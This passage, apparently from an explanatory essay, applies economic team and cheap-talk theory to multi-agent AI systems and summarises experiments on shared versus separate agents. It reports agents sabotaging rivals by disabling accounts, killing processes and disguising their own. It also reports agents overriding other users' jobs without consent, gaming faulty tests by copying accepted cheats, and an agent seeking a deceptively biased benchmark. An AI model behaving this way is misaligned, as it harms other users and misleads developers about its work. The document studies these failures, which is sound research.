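| Weight on own shop | δ | News lost between managers | News lost to head office | Total loss if managers decide | Total loss if head office decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
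| 60% | 0.1 | 9% | 1% | 0.292 | 0.301 |
| 60% | 1 | 6% | 4% | 0.839 | 0.843 |
| 80% | 0.1 | 18% | 2% | 0.304 | 0.321 |
| 80% | 1 | 14% | 8% | 0.916 | 0.892 |

In every row, managers tell head office more than they tell each other, and Alonso and colleagues found that this holds in general. They also found that when coordination becomes more important, communication between managers improves while communication with head office gets worse. Each manager has more reason to let the other know what to expect, but head office's compromise moves further from local taste, so managers gain more by exaggerating to it.

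Managers still know their own customers' taste exactly, which is enough to make local decisions better in the first three rows, even when managers care about the other shop only a quarter as much as their own. Head office does better only in the last row, where the bias is strong and matching matters a lot. Alonso and colleagues also found cases where one division should decide for all. This works best if that division has more private information than the others, the managers are only slightly biased, and the need to coordinate is large.

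### Fewer links or more?

When the agents' goals differ, a message that the reader can't check is worth less. In the computing example, it is worth nothing once the agent wants 25 extra hours. At a given price per token, a designer should therefore pay for fewer such messages.

Messages that carry proof become more valuable when agents' interests diverge. Garicano and Prat describe a model by Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole in which a receiver can either check an argument or rely on what it knows about the sender. The further apart their interests are, the less they rely on trust and the more they need evidence, which takes effort to communicate. Two agents of one developer might therefore exchange only conclusions, while agents of rival firms might also exchange the records that support them.

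Extra sources can help in the same way. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) showed that a receiver can learn the whole truth from more than one biased sender when the question has several dimensions. The receiver can rely on each sender for the part of the question that sender has no reason to mislead about.

A link for checking claims doesn't have to be used often. Suppose an agent gains $5 from a false claim but pays $20 if a check exposes it. At a checking rate of *p*, its expected gain is 5(1 − *p*) − 20*p* dollars, which is negative when *p* is above 20%. The reader needs access to the evidence behind every claim, but needs to check only slightly more than 20% of it. So the network may need more links even though the agents send fewer messages.

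Extra sources help an agent only if it compares them. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so a false one would eventually contradict an honest one, but nobody warned the agent that a scout might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, Claude Mythos 5's accuracy stayed at about 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

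Rewards can also change who talks to whom. Garicano and Prat describe a model by Antoni Calvó-Armengol, Joan de Martí and Prat in which giving a group of units a shared reward makes them communicate more with each other and less with everyone else. A developer who rewards agents by subteam may therefore find that they cooperate well within their subteam but poorly with other subteams.

### One agent for everyone or one agent each

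Two copies of a model have the same weights, but their instructions may tell them to serve different users, play different roles or maximise different scores. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested what happens when each user has a separate agent. Part of the work came from a fellowship programme run by Anthropic. They built four environments in which users' requests compete for something but leave room for sensible compromises:

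- Researchers run jobs overnight on a shared token budget that is too small for all of them.
- Programmers want their corrections added to a shared program before a release, but there isn't time to test them all.
- Patients with urgent problems need appointments at a clinic that is fully booked, so someone has to move a routine patient.
- People order food or book a trip together through personal assistants, and one of them has a special request.

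In each environment, Paliskara and colleagues compared a team, in which every user had their own agent and the agents could message one another, with a single agent that served everyone. These are the results for two models, as a share of the best possible outcome:

| Environment | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
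| Token budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Program release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the personal-assistant environment, the single agent met the special request about twice as often as the team did.

This comparison favours the single agent. It serves everyone and has every request in one context, so it needs no messages, and the users in these scenarios stated their needs honestly. In Alonso and colleagues' model, by contrast, head office hears only what biased managers choose to tell it. If real users learned that a shared agent ranked jobs by urgency, some would probably make their jobs sound more urgent, and the single agent would lose part of its advantage.

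### Why the separate agents did worse

The teams failed in different ways, and with the shared token budget many agents did nothing. In teams of 4, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of GPT-5.6 Sol agents took any action. In teams of 16, those shares were only 10% and 25%, although the larger teams also had different sets of jobs. This looks a little like Holmström's consultants, who each leave work to the other. But an agent that never starts a job also fails its own user, so selfishness is a poor explanation.

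Other agents acted too forcefully. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. The total value of completed jobs can therefore rise while some users are treated badly, and a designer who looks only at the total would miss this.

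At the clinic, teams without a message channel did at least as well as teams with one for every model except GPT-5.6 Terra. With Opus 5, teams without the channel scored 81.0% and teams with it scored 69.5% on the runs that both completed. Agents without the channel still had a common record, because they could read shared patient notes and the calendar.

The personal assistants often acted too early. In 94% to 99% of completed runs, someone sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but the request was in that agent's context when it ordered in only 47% to 67% of runs. The order met the request 56% to 68% of the time when the request was in context, and 19% to 36% of the time when it wasn't.

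### Which remedies worked

Different remedies worked in different environments:

| Environment | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Token budget | An extra agent leads the team and ranks jobs by value | Better than a single agent with 4 or 8 users, but not with 16 |
| Program release | A lead and all the agents know the order of priority, and the lead drops the last correction at once | 97% for both models |
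| Clinic | Agents must book urgent patients the same day, use what other callers tell them, and book before ending the call | 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5 |
| Personal assistants | Software blocks an order until the agent has read all its messages | 73% of failed Opus 5 runs and 62% of failed Sonnet 5 runs succeed when repeated |

When the failed personal-assistant runs were repeated with no changes, 46% succeeded for Opus 5 and 30% for Sonnet 5, so only improvement beyond those rates comes from the block. Letting only a lead place the order fixed about as many runs as changing nothing, and a lead doesn't solve the problem if it hasn't read the request either.

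A lead wasn't essential for the program release. Opus 5 agents did about as well without one if they knew the order of priority, and so did Sonnet 5 agents if their instructions also told them to drop the last correction. The teams had lacked a common rule for whose work comes first. Without it, they added corrections in an order that agreed with the order of value for 19% to 49% of pairs, compared with 97% to 100% for the single agent.

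Anthropic likewise found that naming a leader isn't enough. It had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game. It only asked some groups to form teams, gave others a list of teams to form, and in others made one agent a chief executive who assigned work to the rest. All the games were bad, and the instructions made little difference. The model mattered more. Groups running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 merged only a small part of the code they proposed. Groups running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only groups running Sonnet 5 merged a large share of their code while also doing real work on shared files.

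### Agents with conflicting orders

Unlike the users in *Worse Together*, those in another of Anthropic's experiments could not compromise. Three copies of one model were each told to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed.

With every model Anthropic tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage one another's work. They disabled one another's accounts, ran programs that kept shutting down their rivals' processes, and disguised their own processes. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, although in some of these one agent had locked the others out and then restored their access.

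A truce ends the damage but doesn't satisfy the users, a point made in the title of the commentary *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026). In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to keep whichever version ran fastest, and the other agents gave up what their users had asked for. The agent working in Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. It behaved much like Crawford and Sobel's sender, except that it made a proposal instead of a report.

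The agents could not have satisfied all three instructions with any communication network. Someone with authority over all three users had to choose a language, and in many of the successful episodes the agents stopped and asked for a human to decide.

### A shared goal that is not the designer's

Agents can also agree with each other and still not do what their developer wants. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that a correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past a test, and an agent could report the fault instead. Agents could also see a record of their teammates' work.

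Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Only 4% of its agents cheated when the record contained only honest work, but 94% did when it showed that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat. Rejecting cheats gave only partial protection, because 34% of agents cheated after seeing a cheat even though an AI reviewer had rejected nearly all the cheats they saw. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The result depends heavily on the model, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where the record showed an accepted cheat.

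Those agents had all started to pursue the same local measure, passing the visible tests, which no longer matched the developer's goal of correct code. Team theory assumes that the members maximise the payoff the designer cares about, so it doesn't cover this failure.

Links between agents spread corrections as well as cheating. After three rounds, 12% of agents in the networks were cheating when honest agents posted warnings, compared with 30% when honest agents stayed silent. In smaller teams, a warning worked much better before the system had accepted the cheat than afterwards. A developer should therefore be slow to mark work as accepted, and should let warnings reach at least every agent that the work reaches.

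Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog reports a related result for simulated consultancies and software teams. Agents with different roles and a common business goal found more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent did. The business goal left out part of what their developer wanted.

### Lapses of skill or differences of motive?

The agents may instead have been bad at teamwork. An LLM agent's "motive" can just mean the objective its behaviour tends to serve, and an agent can serve the shared objective clumsily.

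Good evidence supports this reply. Stanford HAI reported that the CooperBench pairs did worse than one agent even though their tasks were compatible. In *Worse Together*, agents that did nothing failed their own users, and many personal assistants did better once software made them read their messages. Opus 5 failed to book some of the clinic's patients with scattered information in time, and in 80% of those cases at least one agent had all the important facts by the end. Anthropic also gave groups of four agents a common task, choosing between two options, with the decisive facts split among the agents. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups running other models 17% to 36%, although single agents with all the facts scored close to 100%.

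Lack of skill is a much weaker explanation for the agents that disguised their programs or fixed prices, because those agents were rather good at pursuing the goals in their own instructions. It also doesn't easily explain Vaid's results, in which agents copied the same cheat far more often when it was labeled as accepted by the system, even though the label didn't make the cheat any easier to write.

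A researcher could separate the two explanations by changing only the agents' goals. Each agent would keep its own user's request, its own context and the same message channel, but would have instructions to maximise the value of everyone's jobs. With the shared token budget, Opus 5 scored 64% as a single agent and 30% as a team. If a team with the common goal scored 55%, different goals would account for about 25 of the 34 points lost, whereas a score of 32% would attribute only about 2 points to them. The existing remedies can't separate the explanations, because telling a lead to rank jobs by value gives it both a common goal and advice on how to reach it.

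Checking who benefits from the mistakes would also help distinguish careless agents from those that favour their users. A careless agent should hurt its own user about as often as anyone else, while one that favours its user should make mistakes that mostly benefit that user. In 58% of Opus 5's personal-assistant runs and 53% of Sonnet 5's, Paliskara and colleagues found claims about people that the speaker's information didn't support. Sorting those claims by who stood to gain would show whether they were accidental or deliberate.

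Testing stronger models is also informative, because failures of skill should become rarer as models improve, while failures of motive might not. Anthropic's Mythos models reached more truces than older ones, but they could also lock out their rivals faster. Developers may train future agents to work together, as Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicts. If they reward each agent for its own user's result, the agents could get better at cooperating when it suits that user and at misleading others when it doesn't.
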